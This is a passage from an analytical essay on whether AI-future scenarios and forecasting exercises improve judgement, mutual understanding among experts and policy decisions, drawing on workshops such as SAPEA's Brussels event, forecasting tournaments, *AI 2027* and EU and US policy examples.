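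Reading a second scenario doesn't necessarily help. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues asked people to forecast product demand or a stock index, assuming that a best or worst case came true. People who had seen both cases gave more extreme forecasts, even though what follows from the worst case shouldn't depend on whether someone has also read the best case.

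Newspapers also misread *AI 2027*. Its title refers to the year its authors thought most likely, not the year by which they thought the event would probably have happened. If someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but it still has an 80 percent chance of being wrong. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains of substantial errors in articles about its forecasts. Several papers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, had compared the old most likely year with newer median dates, which made the change look bigger than it was. The group admits that it hadn't displayed the comparable figures very prominently. The reporters were right that *AI 2027* was a prediction, so their mistake is weaker evidence about explorative scenarios than the two experiments are.

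### Experiments in simulated futures

Both forecasters and storytellers rely on people's guesses about how others will behave. In 2025 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed testing such behaviour directly, which they called "science fiction science". *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as simulating a future environment and studying how people interact with the technology in it.

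To test part of the panel's story about Mrs Novak, researchers could install a companion in a furnished flat and invite old people to stay for a few days. They could tell half of them, chosen at random, that the companion reports to an insurer, and see how many in each group switch it off or stop mentioning their aches and pains. That would replace a guess about one step in the story with a measurement. It wouldn't show what happens after fifteen years, when customs have changed along with the devices, because the volunteers would have today's habits and morals.

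Rahwan and colleagues also restrict the method to technologies that have reached about level 4 on a nine-level readiness scale, where 1 means someone has observed the basic principles and 9 means full operation. They think people can't imagine a technology below level 4 well enough for the results to be informative. Companion chatbots are already at level 9.

Fröhling and colleagues tested whether AI agents could help anticipate the consequences of less mature technologies. The agents traced the direct and knock-on consequences of four products, which ranged in maturity from companion chatbots down to a "death app" for end-of-life guidance, at level 2. Groups of 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the same exercise. The agents named many risks to society as a whole. The experts named fewer and less sweeping risks, but the specialists who rated the lists thought the experts' risks more likely.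 A forecaster would expect this, since every extra link in a chain of consequences lowers its probability. These ratings are opinions, though, and nobody yet knows which risks will materialise.

### What would settle the dispute

None of these experiments gave experts from different fields either scenarios or forecasting questions and then waited to see whose advice proved better. A better experiment would randomly assign several hundred experts to four groups. The first would work with scenarios, the second would estimate probabilities using data on similar past events, the third would do both, and the fourth would only discuss the same facts for the same length of time. All four groups would then give probabilities for events that could happen within a year or two, and recommend policies.

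Researchers could score the probabilities by squaring the gap between each one and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave an event an 80 percent chance would score 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it didn't, so lower is better. The questions would have to include plenty of surprises as well as cases like Canada, where nothing changed. If the scenario group gave higher probabilities to surprises whether or not they happened, and scored worse overall, then stories distort judgement. Stories improve judgement if the group mainly gave higher probabilities to surprises that did happen and that the other groups had overlooked. This comparison would also show which reading of the Istanbul result is right.

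The recommendations need a separate score, because a group could be poor at probabilities and still choose policies that work well whatever happens. The two camps should agree on the scoring before they start. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) proposes such collaborations, in which rival schools stake their reputations on the result.

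Such an experiment could settle the matter only for predictions about the next few years. Tetlock said in a class published by Edge (2015) that anyone would find it very hard to do appreciably better than chance on questions about five years ahead. A forecaster who gives the ministry a precise probability for 2040 therefore deserves as much suspicion as a storyteller.

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) recommends combining the two methods by having people judge how likely different scenarios are. For a distant future, the panel could do this with questions that will be settled early. It might ask whether, before the end of 2028, any insurer will cut home visits based on a companion's data. If one does, the panel should take more seriously the two worlds in which the insurer is in control, and it will still have twelve years to do something about them.

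## Do scenario exercises help experts from different fields understand one another?

When people say a scenario exercise helped its participants understand one another, they may mean that the participants came to agree, that they still disagree but can now explain one another's reasons, or that they learned something about themselves, such as an assumption they had never put into words.

The economist and the sociologist on Mrs Novak's panel disagreed about whether a carer's visit delivers care or is itself part of the care. If both end up recommending five visits a week, they agree. If the economist can state the sociologist's case in a way the sociologist would accept, she understands it, even if she still recommends four visits. If she notices that she has always treated visits as a cost, she has become aware of an assumption, though she may have learned nothing about the sociologist.

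Any of these can happen without the others. A group may agree only because its members want to leave. The engineer and the geriatrician both favoured autonomy, but would have disagreed more if they had understood each other. Organisers can see agreement in a show of hands, but the other two outcomes are harder to detect, and few organisers have tried to detect them.

### Twenty-seven experts in Brussels

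In July 2023 Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, asked the Commission's chief scientific advisers how the EU should take up AI in science. The EU's Scientific Advice Mechanism held a workshop on 26 and 27 October to imagine AI-enabled research in 2035. SAPEA, a consortium of European academy networks, chose the 27 experts, and the School of International Futures designed and ran the sessions. SAPEA's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) gives an unusually full account of the workshop.

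The organisers wanted experts from fields including AI governance, the arts and humanities, health, cybersecurity and defence. They selected first for scientific excellence and academic discipline, then for a spread of countries, career stages and genders. The experts met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

The participants began with postcards that had not been chosen for the exercise, using the pictures to think of topics that got too little attention. After several rounds of sharing, they had nine topics, which they sorted into five themes, with one group working on each. The groups then drew "futures wheels", which trace the consequences of a change, and then the consequences of those. In one example from SAPEA's report, datasets replace publications as scientists' main product, and "publish or perish" careers may then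 disappear. Each group also considered how several such changes might combine, and turned the result into the cover of a popular science magazine from 2035.

On the second morning the groups used a technique called "three horizons", in which they compared their imagined 2035 with the present and asked what would have to happen in between. They then discussed topics of their own choosing, and one of these discussions produced a plan for a European AI institute. The programme included 95 minutes for building the worlds and ten for the final takeaways and priorities.

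In one story, an AI called S.A.M. solves climate change under the supervision of human committees. The experts are polymaths who use "mutually understandable terminology", so they wouldn't need a workshop like this one to understand one another. Another story divides people into Purists, who shun AI, and Adopters, who rely on it so heavily that their minds weaken. Adopters who have fallen for false information try to save face with "AI detoxes". In a third, self-sufficient robots do all the science and publish it in their own journals. When a human supervisor catches a robot plagiarising, a committee tries the robot and may take away its body.

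The Purists and Adopters may well have come from a real disagreement. Elsewhere SAPEA describes a coming split between scientists who want to know why an AI's answer is right and those who, like engineers, test whether it works and then use it. It is hard to tell whether the experts at the workshop divided in this way, or whether either side came to see the other's point, because SAPEA and the School of International Futures sorted the notes from every table by theme and left out who held which view. This anonymity probably made people speak more freely. SAPEA doesn't mention any survey of the participants before or after the workshop.

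### The theorem nobody expected

The participants suggested that AI was unlikely to be creative by 2035. It would not come up with "genuinely new ideas such as new mathematical theorems", though it might test ideas and analyse data much faster than before.

Three years later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

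Mathematicians had failed for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a conjecture becomes a theorem only when somebody proves it. A defender of the workshop could point out that Riemann thought of the statement and that Alpöge guided the work, but by Alpöge's own account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". SAPEA also records the view that general-purpose models, of which Claude is one, are ineffective for research.

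The guess was understandable in October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. It is more surprising that it remained after a day and a half of discussion among 27 people, some of whom had just imagined robots doing all the science by 2035. Even the paragraph that calls AI uncreative mentions that it could help scientists generate ideas that aren't obvious reworkings of old ones. The group had imagined the right possibility, but the programme didn't require anyone to compare the stories with the judgement or say how likely either was. "Unlikely" is a prediction, and an official deciding what to fund would read it as one, even though SAPEA says the aim was not to predict the future.

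A mixed group can correct a mistake if one member recognises it, says so, and is believed. The engineer on Mrs Novak's panel assumed that sending an alert was enough until a third person asked who went to the flat. But a group can't correct a mistake that all its members share, and inviting people from more fields doesn't help if they have no independent knowledge of the matter. A lawyer or a historian has little reason to hold a separate opinion about whether AI will prove theorems and will sensibly defer to the computer scientists at the table, so 27 experts may hold only a few independent opinions on that question.

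A lawyer can correct a computer scientist about liability, and mixing fields also helps a group cover more subjects. The participants discussed liability, copyright, energy use, data quality and the right to avoid AI altogether, and no single discipline would have covered all of these. But a group can cover many subjects without its members understanding one another any better.

### What other organisers recorded

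Other exercises that brought people together to imagine AI futures have varied widely in length. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, on innovation and jobs in 2045. The series "Positive AI Economic Futures" began in April 2020 with AI specialists, economists and science fiction authors, according to CHAI's *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize Virtual Workshop* (2020). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) assesses "Intelligence Rising", a role-playing game about a race to develop AI, after 43 games.

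In May 2026, a Berlin research cluster and a science fiction bookshop held "Contested Futures", the subject of SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026). That same month, researchers in Uppsala discussed AI without writing scenarios, as SCAS's *Interdisciplinary Discussions and Disagreements Pave the Ways Forward for AI in Academia* (2026) recounts.

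| Exercise | Who took part | Time | Evidence about the participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU workshop | 27 experts | A day and a half | Unattributed notes of what they said |
| CEPS | 15 outside experts and 6 CEPS staff | Two days | Votes, and changes to the scenarios |
| Positive AI Economic Futures | More than 150 experts | A series of workshops and interviews | Summaries, and feedback on one event |
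| Intelligence Rising | Players in 43 games | Four years of games | Facilitators' impressions, and surveys |
| Contested Futures | 17 people, not all of them experts | Three hours | A few remarks |
| Uppsala | About 30 researchers | Three days | A summary of the discussions |

The CEPS workshop provides the best evidence that experts influenced one another's reasoning. One group worked on world politics and the funding of AI research, the other on the pace of AI progress and its effect on jobs. Each developed four scenarios that CEPS had outlined. The groups then reviewed each other's work, putting blue dots on whatever followed logically and red dots on apparent fallacies.

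Some scenarios changed as a result. The politics group had imagined a world with coordinated rules and market-led research, in which states were weak and technology companies wrote the standards. Reviewers challenged this, and in a second version coordination strengthened governments and let them enforce the rules. The group had also included implanted identity chips and social credit scores in a world of state-led research, and it kept them when reviewers said that these could appear in other scenarios too. But it accepted that it had forgotten about industry. The group probably understood both objections, since it accepted one and rejected the other.

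The experts then voted on which futures belonged together. Both groups strongly linked market-driven research with very fast progress and the replacement of workers, and government-driven research with slower progress and tools that assist workers. The moderators counted these votes without debate, so the agreement across fields may only reflect a shared picture, common in Brussels, of reckless companies and careful states. A minority pointed out that governments that pooled their resources might also make very fast progress. Aires Gomes and colleagues observe that the majority view assumes that companies can build AGI.

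On the second day, the experts came closer to recognizing their assumptions. CEPS had given them "automation" and "augmentation" as opposites, the first replacing workers and the second helping them. When mixed groups tried to plan policies, they began to have trouble applying the distinction. If a tool lets three people do the work of four, it helps three workers and replaces one. The experts also found that augmentation meant different things in different places. In a factory it might mainly prevent injuries, while in a professional firm it might produce faster work or more clients. This is the same problem the engineer and geriatrician had with "autonomy", but in a real workshop. The scenario made everyone aware of the problem, though the group didn't resolve it.

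The evidence has an obvious weakness because the CEPS report's eight authors all had a role in the workshop. Four took part as experts, two moderated and two took notes. They were well placed to see what happened, but they also had a strong incentive to judge the discussions fruitful.

The "Positive AI Economic Futures" series ended with six visions and no consensus. *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021) describes two camps. One thought that people freed from traditional work could devote themselves to learning, volunteering or whatever else they found satisfying, and usually supported a universal basic income. The other saw a basic income as an admission of failure, because it assumes that most people will have nothing of economic value to offer, and wanted people to earn a living from services such as therapy and tutoring. Russell and Susskind conclude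 that either camp's future would require a radical change in education and science. If the camps accepted this, they agreed on an action for opposite reasons, which is all that cooperation requires. But Russell and Susskind drew this conclusion themselves and don't report asking the camps whether they accepted it.

One event in the series, an online workshop for about 90 people, included exercises that might teach people to understand someone else's point of view. Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop*, by one of the event's designers, describes them. Each team designed a "dashboard" of things that a good society should measure and improve, and another team explained how pursuing those measures could go badly wrong. Later, participants played people of the future and discussed, in character, what they owed society and whether their lives had meaning. Playing a citizen of the future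 for half an hour is good practice at imagining other lives, but it doesn't necessarily teach an economist how a computer scientist thinks. The designer calls the event a striking success, based on "great feedback".

At the Berlin workshop, a change in mood could easily be mistaken for a change in understanding. The 17 participants included a doctoral student, a pensioner who had worked in IT, and the head of AI at a Bavarian firm. They split into three groups, which worked on a dystopia, a utopia and something in between. In *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026), the political scientist who guided the utopian group recalls that everyone in it was enthusiastic, and that one man was deeply moved because he had never before thought so positively about the future. But the organisers had told everyone in the group to imagine a future they would like, and gave them an hour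 to do it, so they had little chance to discover where they differed. The finished stories don't show whether the participants came to understand one another either, because the coaches wrote them afterwards (SCRIPTS, *Contested Futures*, 2026).

The more relevant remark came in the final discussion, when a participant noticed how strongly people's worldviews shaped the causes and effects they projected into the future. This showed awareness of assumptions after only an afternoon, but it was a single remark by one person.

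The game "Intelligence Rising" should eventually provide better evidence. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, reports in *Intelligence Rising* that the organisers observe players and survey them before and after the game. It promised publications based on these results. So far, Gruetzemacher and colleagues can offer only facilitators' impressions of changed beliefs and greater empathy. Facilitators who have watched dozens of games will recognise patterns that newcomers would miss, but they can't see whether players still think differently a month later.

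The Uppsala meeting casts doubt on the idea that scenarios are essential. Participants brought personal objects that reflected their relationship with AI, and on the second day they made paper maps. One map showed technology racing ahead in a fast boat, academia following in a large, slow one, and workers and ethics sharing a boat so small that it was almost invisible. The objects and discussions raised the same problem that scenario practitioners want to solve. People asked what their terms meant, and several objected that "AI" had come to mean chatbots, although robots and factories had used AI for years. They also asked whether "we" meant scholars, their institutions or everyone. The organisers credit open discussion and disagreement without anxiety. If they are right, a story, a postcard or an object from home may work equally well to get people talking.

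*Dialectical AI in Foresight* reports a rare exercise whose effects were measured. An international group of students assessed scenarios with an AI system that challenged their reasoning. Their judgements of how likely the scenarios were converged faster, and they improved in "futures literacy", the ability to think well about the future. But faster agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they understood one another better, and it may have come partly from using the same AI. Students also have fewer professional habits to overcome than experienced specialists.

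### Opponents who tried to persuade each other

Forecasting researchers have instead brought together people who disagree and recorded their opinions as numbers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 "superforecasters" (people with a proven record in short-term prediction) and 89 experts estimated the chances of catastrophes such as nuclear war and disaster caused by AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules rewarded participants for their own accuracy and for persuasive reasoning that improved other people's forecasts.

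In a four-month forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online with others of their own type. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again before their members gave new individual forecasts. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and remained so at the end. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side "materially moved the other's views".

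People who had months to argue, a reward for persuading and a private estimate to defend hardly converged, which should make us suspicious of workshops that reach agreement in a day. Workshop participants rarely have to commit to a position beforehand, so nobody can tell whether they have changed their minds or merely stopped arguing. But long-run probabilities may be unusually hard to agree on, and the same people might have found it easier to agree on a policy.

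The tournament also tested whether two kinds of expertise cover each other's mistakes. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But both had underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI systems went on to achieve on three tests:

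| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters would have done better on these questions if they had listened more to the experts. But averaging the two groups' forecasts would still have given each result less than a one-in-three chance. The groups had different skills but were wrong in the same direction, much like the 27 experts in Brussels.

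In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, this time to find out why 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics disagreed. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Again, neither group changed its forecast much. They expected one of the best cruxes to close only about a twentieth of the gap between their forecasts.

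Yet they learned that much of their dispute was about how soon AI would do harm and how bad it would be, which the tournament hadn't shown. The worried group put the chance that AI would do severe harm, including but not limited to extinction, at some point in the next thousand years at 40 percent. The sceptics put it at 30, so they were far from thinking AI harmless. Judging the exercise by agreement alone would have made it a failure and missed what the two groups learned about their dispute.

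The most successful case of mutual understanding happened without a joint scenario exercise, though one side had written a famous scenario, *AI 2027*. In April 2025, the month that scenario appeared, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that AI would spread through the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet had. In their newsletter of the same name, they warn that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

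That July, people from both sides attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who was there, drafted a statement, and both sides rewrote it until they were satisfied. The result, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, contains eleven points of agreement.

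Much depended on the definition of "strong AGI", which the signatories took to mean AI that can do virtually everything people do, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* team accepted that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that things would not be normal at all if it arrived within a decade. They still disagreed about how likely that was, and about whether anyone could build such a system in a laboratory without long experience of the real world. But each side now knew what would prove it wrong, and both had approved a text that set out the two views.

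The signatories understood each other very well but may still have shared a mistake about the world. They all expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 the world would look much as it did in 2025, with AI unable to discover new science independently. About a year later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The *AI 2027* side's median dates for strong AGI had been 2030, 2033 and 2035 when they signed. They now expected AI that could replace the best AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

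These panels also don't show whether scenarios help people from different fields understand one another. They measured opinions carefully but chose participants mainly for their skill at forecasting or their views on risk. The workshops did mix fields, but they measured almost nothing. The signatories of the joint statement all worked on AI, and a lawyer and a neuroscientist might find it much harder to agree on what a term means. None of these efforts compared scenarios with another way of spending the same time, so the evidence can't show that the stories caused any improvement in understanding. A good exercise probably helps people notice unclear words and hidden assumptions, as at CEPS, but it probably doesn't make committed opponents agree.

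### How to find out

A fair test could use 240 experts from four fields, such as medicine, law, economics and computer science, in sixty groups with one person from each field. Every group would have one day and the same facts about the same decision. Researchers would randomly assign fifteen groups to each of four methods: writing scenarios, starting from personal objects, looking for cruxes, or simply talking with an equally skilled facilitator. They would compare whole groups rather than individuals, because members of a group influence one another.

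Agreement is easier to measure than understanding. Each expert privately writes down a recommendation and how sure they are of it before the session, after it, and again six months later, which would show whether any change lasted.

To test whether experts understand one another, each writes half a page arguing for a colleague's position. Judges from the colleague's field compare it with a half-page by someone who holds that position, and try to pick the genuine one. If they do no better than chance, the expert has grasped the argument. Each expert should also take the test before the session, since some doctors, for example, already know how economists think.

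To test whether groups notice assumptions, the researchers could plant one in the briefing. The briefing for Mrs Novak's panel might offer three policies that all include an AI companion, and the researchers would count how many groups asked about a future without one. They could also plant a factual mistake that only the lawyers are likely to spot, and see whether the other members accept the correction.

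If the scenario groups write more convincing half-pages than the groups that only talked, the practitioners are right. If both do equally well, a ministry can skip the stories and spend the money on a good facilitator. The worst result for scenarios would be more agreement without better understanding. That would mean the stories had worked like Grinnell's rules for labelling specimens, which let people cooperate without finding out what they disagreed about.

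Organisers could start with a much smaller exercise. At the Brussels workshop, each expert could have spent ten minutes at the beginning and ten at the end writing down the chance that AI would prove an important new theorem by 2035, and the best reason for thinking otherwise. SAPEA could then have compared the answers to see whether the experts disagreed and whether they had listened to one another.

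## Do imagined futures change decisions about AI?

Suppose the health ministry receives the panel's four stories about Mrs Novak and, a year later, guarantees a weekly visit to every old person with a companion. Suppose also that the carers' union had already been asking for this, and that a newspaper had just reported that an old man lay on his kitchen floor for two days while his device sent alerts that nobody read. The panel would probably take the credit, but the worry that led the ministry to appoint the panel could also have led it to pay for the visits, even if it had never received the stories.

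It is hard to show that a vision changed a decision, because something else may have caused both, or the decision may have shaped the vision. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted investment in AI, and that people then became more worried about where such fast development might lead. The paper offers this as a simpler explanation than the complaint that talk of AI destroying humanity has driven up hype and investment.

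### Four tests

Four tests help to distinguish a vision's influence on a decision from coincidence. The vision should predate even the early drafts of the decision, since ministries often settle on a policy months before they announce it. The decision-makers should cite the vision, preferably in private papers from the time, because ministers can publicly cite any vision that suits a choice they have already made. They should have had a rival vision they could have followed instead. And the decision should differ from what their interests alone would have led them to do.

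That last test is the hardest to pass and the most informative. If an insurer reads a story about Mrs Novak and pays for more visits from her carer, the story probably mattered. A decision to cut her visits would be very weak evidence of the story's influence, because insurers like to save money anyway. The ministry could make the test easier to apply by writing down what it expected to decide before it opened the panel's report, but governments hardly ever keep such a record.

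### National AI strategies

National AI strategies usually describe a future and commit money to it in the same document, so they seem an obvious place to look for imagined futures influencing decisions. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) analysed 14 strategy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, dated between July 2017 and June 2021. The documents included a Chinese development plan, a summary of a White House summit and a speech by President Emmanuel Macron. They first read all the documents for common themes, regardless of country, and then worked out how the themes fitted together into a story.

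The four governments all describe AI as a revolution that nobody can stop. Some passages present it as a complete break with the past, others as the latest in a line of great inventions. The governments say rival countries are already racing ahead, so the nation must adopt AI or lose its prosperity and security. They also say the nation needs leadership because nobody knows whether the results will be good or bad. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is inconsistent, since leaders can do little to direct an unstoppable force. But the inconsistency helps politicians, because it lets them present their programme as unavoidable and still take credit for it.

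Governments drew very different futures from this story. Germany wanted "AI made in Germany" for its factories and self-determination for every citizen. Macron invoked Descartes and promised to keep democracies from succumbing to an "Orwellian syndrome". The Trump administration wanted to remove barriers for American industry. China's plan described systems that would detect changes in group psychology and help the state maintain social stability.

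Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that these visions help to bring about the futures they describe, and may eventually lock countries into them. A government announces a vision and pays for it, which creates laboratories, companies and rules that depend on the vision. The vision was at first only one option, but by then politicians have promised it and staked their reputations on its success. Changing course would be embarrassing and expensive, so the government has to deliver what it promised.

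National AI strategies could plausibly lock countries into the futures they describe, but the study doesn't test this. Bareis and Katzenbach concentrated on the structure of the arguments rather than on the funding and regulation in the documents. They didn't check whether Germany spent more on factories than it otherwise would have, or whether any programme survived only because a minister had promised it. They also observe that new governments revise strategies and sometimes abandon them, as happened in the United States after the 2016 election, so the lock-in can't be very strong yet.

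The strategies do badly on the four tests. The vision and the spending appear together, so the order of publication can't show which came first, although it could for South Korea's nuclear programme. Officials cite the strategies, but their own governments wrote them. The four countries offer four rival visions, but nothing suggests that the German government ever considered China's. In *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI*, an interview with Nova (2019), Katzenbach regretted the lack of visions of AI as a public good, so at least one alternative seems to have been scarce.

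Interests explain most of the remaining differences. Germany has a large manufacturing industry, America has the biggest technology companies, and the Chinese Communist Party wants social stability. Each government imagined an AI that suited what it already had or wanted. Bareis and Katzenbach find the differences unsurprising, given how much the countries differ in culture, politics and economics.

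The definition of an imaginary adds to the problem. Richter and her co-authors include funding and state action in it, so researchers are bound to find that imaginaries come with funding. To learn why some visions attract funding and others don't, researchers would need to start with a collection that includes both.

### From BRAIN to RAISE

Any influence of the October 2023 EU workshop is easier to trace, because the experts there imagined a particular institution and the EU later launched something similar. They called their institute BRAIN (Brussels AI Network) and took inspiration from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the MIT Media Lab. According to SAPEA, BRAIN would have a central hub, satellite centres across Europe, and a shared cloud with certified datasets. Researchers from the sciences and humanities would work there for short or long periods.

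In 2024 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended a European institute for AI in science. On 3 November 2025 the Commission launched the pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (European Commission, 2025) describes RAISE as a "virtual European institute" that will pool computing power, data, talent and research funding. The pilot has €107 million, of which €75 million is for networks that train and attract researchers. Another €600 million from the EU's research programme will buy time on very large AI computing centres.

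The workshop came two years before RAISE, and anyone there could have passed the idea on to the Commission. Four members of the Commission's science advice unit attended, along with four observers from elsewhere in the Commission and its research agencies. The advisers' assignment from the Commission also included vision and foresight, which the workshop was supposed to cover. But SAPEA kept the workshop report separate from its working group's evidence review on the same subject, so the workshop was not part of the formal route for evidence.

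The launch announcement mentions neither the workshop nor the advisers. It presents RAISE as part of two strategies that the Commission published in October 2025, one on AI in science and one on applying AI in industry. Press releases seldom mention where an idea came from, so the omission is weak evidence. A reference to BRAIN in an early draft of the science strategy would be much more informative.

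BRAIN and RAISE both combine computing power, data and talent from many countries, but this is weak evidence that one influenced the other, because nearly any European AI institute would do the same. Shared unusual details would be stronger evidence, but most of BRAIN's are missing from the announcement of RAISE. Workshop participants wanted a central building because they thought people have better ideas when they meet, whereas RAISE is virtual. BRAIN would have studied the philosophy and social effects of AI instead of trying to develop faster algorithms, while RAISE is supposed to drive the development of frontier AI, make Europe more competitive and strengthen its "technological sovereignty". The announcement doesn't mention the workshop's "fail is OK" culture, and the humanities appear only in a commissioner's list of fields where RAISE will apply its models.

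Older proposals are a more likely source. Europeans had talked about a "CERN for AI" for years before the workshop, and CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, had campaigned for something similar since 2018. The participants mentioned CERN, which suggests that they were drawing on this idea too. They had also received a draft literature review before they arrived. BRAIN and RAISE probably come from the same source. If so, the workshop may have reminded officials of an idea they already knew, but it didn't originate that idea.

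Other participants wanted Europe to build its own technology giants, or to fund academic research for decades. The Commission's choice of an institute that coordinates national resources is little evidence of the workshop's influence, because coordinating national resources is what the Commission usually does. Adopting one of the workshop's stranger suggestions, such as a budget for "crazy ideas", would have been stronger evidence.

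### A vice-president reads a scenario

US Vice President JD Vance was a much more powerful reader of a forecasting scenario, *AI 2027*. On 11 February 2025, he told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Fortune, 2025, carrying an Associated Press story). Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario on 3 April. On 15 May, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published his conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome later that month.

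Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, reproduces much of what Vance said about AI. After listing some of his worries, Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper or its author, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027* and Kokotajlo. Others soon used the remark to recommend the scenario. Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, used "JD Vance read it" near the top, although he wrote more carefully in the first paragraph that Vance "claims to have read it".

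Vance had evidently not adopted the scenario's view of the future. He expected relatively slow change and didn't think AI would put large numbers of people out of work. He cited the cash machine, which people had expected to eliminate bank tellers. His view is closer to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that change will be gradual, than to a story in which superintelligence arrives within three years. He worried more that teenagers would become attached to chatbots, and that AI could destroy cybersecurity or disrupt communications in space.

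Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

Some readers of the interview thought *AI 2027* had failed, because Vance had read a warning about an arms race and responded by worrying about losing it. Others found it remarkable that a vice-president didn't reject a pause outright, because American officials had talked about beating China in one technology after another for over a decade. The second group is right that the scenario didn't start the race. But Vance only said "I don't know," which is far from a policy, and we can't tell whether reading the scenario changed his answer, because nobody had asked him the same question in February.

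The scenario comes closest to passing the test of citation, since a senior official said he had read it. But he didn't say it had influenced any decision, and nothing in the interview connects it to one. Vance still seemed uneasy about AI in the autumn of 2026, when Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted his remarks on a Christian podcast with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. A month later, Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argued that the administration could oppose slowing AI down by treating American technological leadership as a matter of national security. That is a critic's opinion, but Vance had used much the same reasoning in Rome.

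If the US government slows AI development, the scenario's admirers will have to rule out many other causes before they can credit the scenario. These include cyberattacks, anxious voters and warnings from AI companies.

It would also be unfair to judge *AI 2027* only by whether officials followed it, because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation". They hoped to start a conversation, and they did. Their next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is better suited to the four tests because it describes what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is detailed, so historians will be able to look for its more unusual steps in any agreement the two countries reach. Those steps would be better evidence of the scenario's influence than a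 general promise to cooperate, which could have come from anywhere.

### Do stories of extinction hide present harms?

Many critics fear that stories about AI exterminating humanity will lead politicians and voters to pay less attention to biased software, disinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to ordinary people. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants.

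One group read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

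The frightening headlines slightly raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did. Participants in every group considered AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

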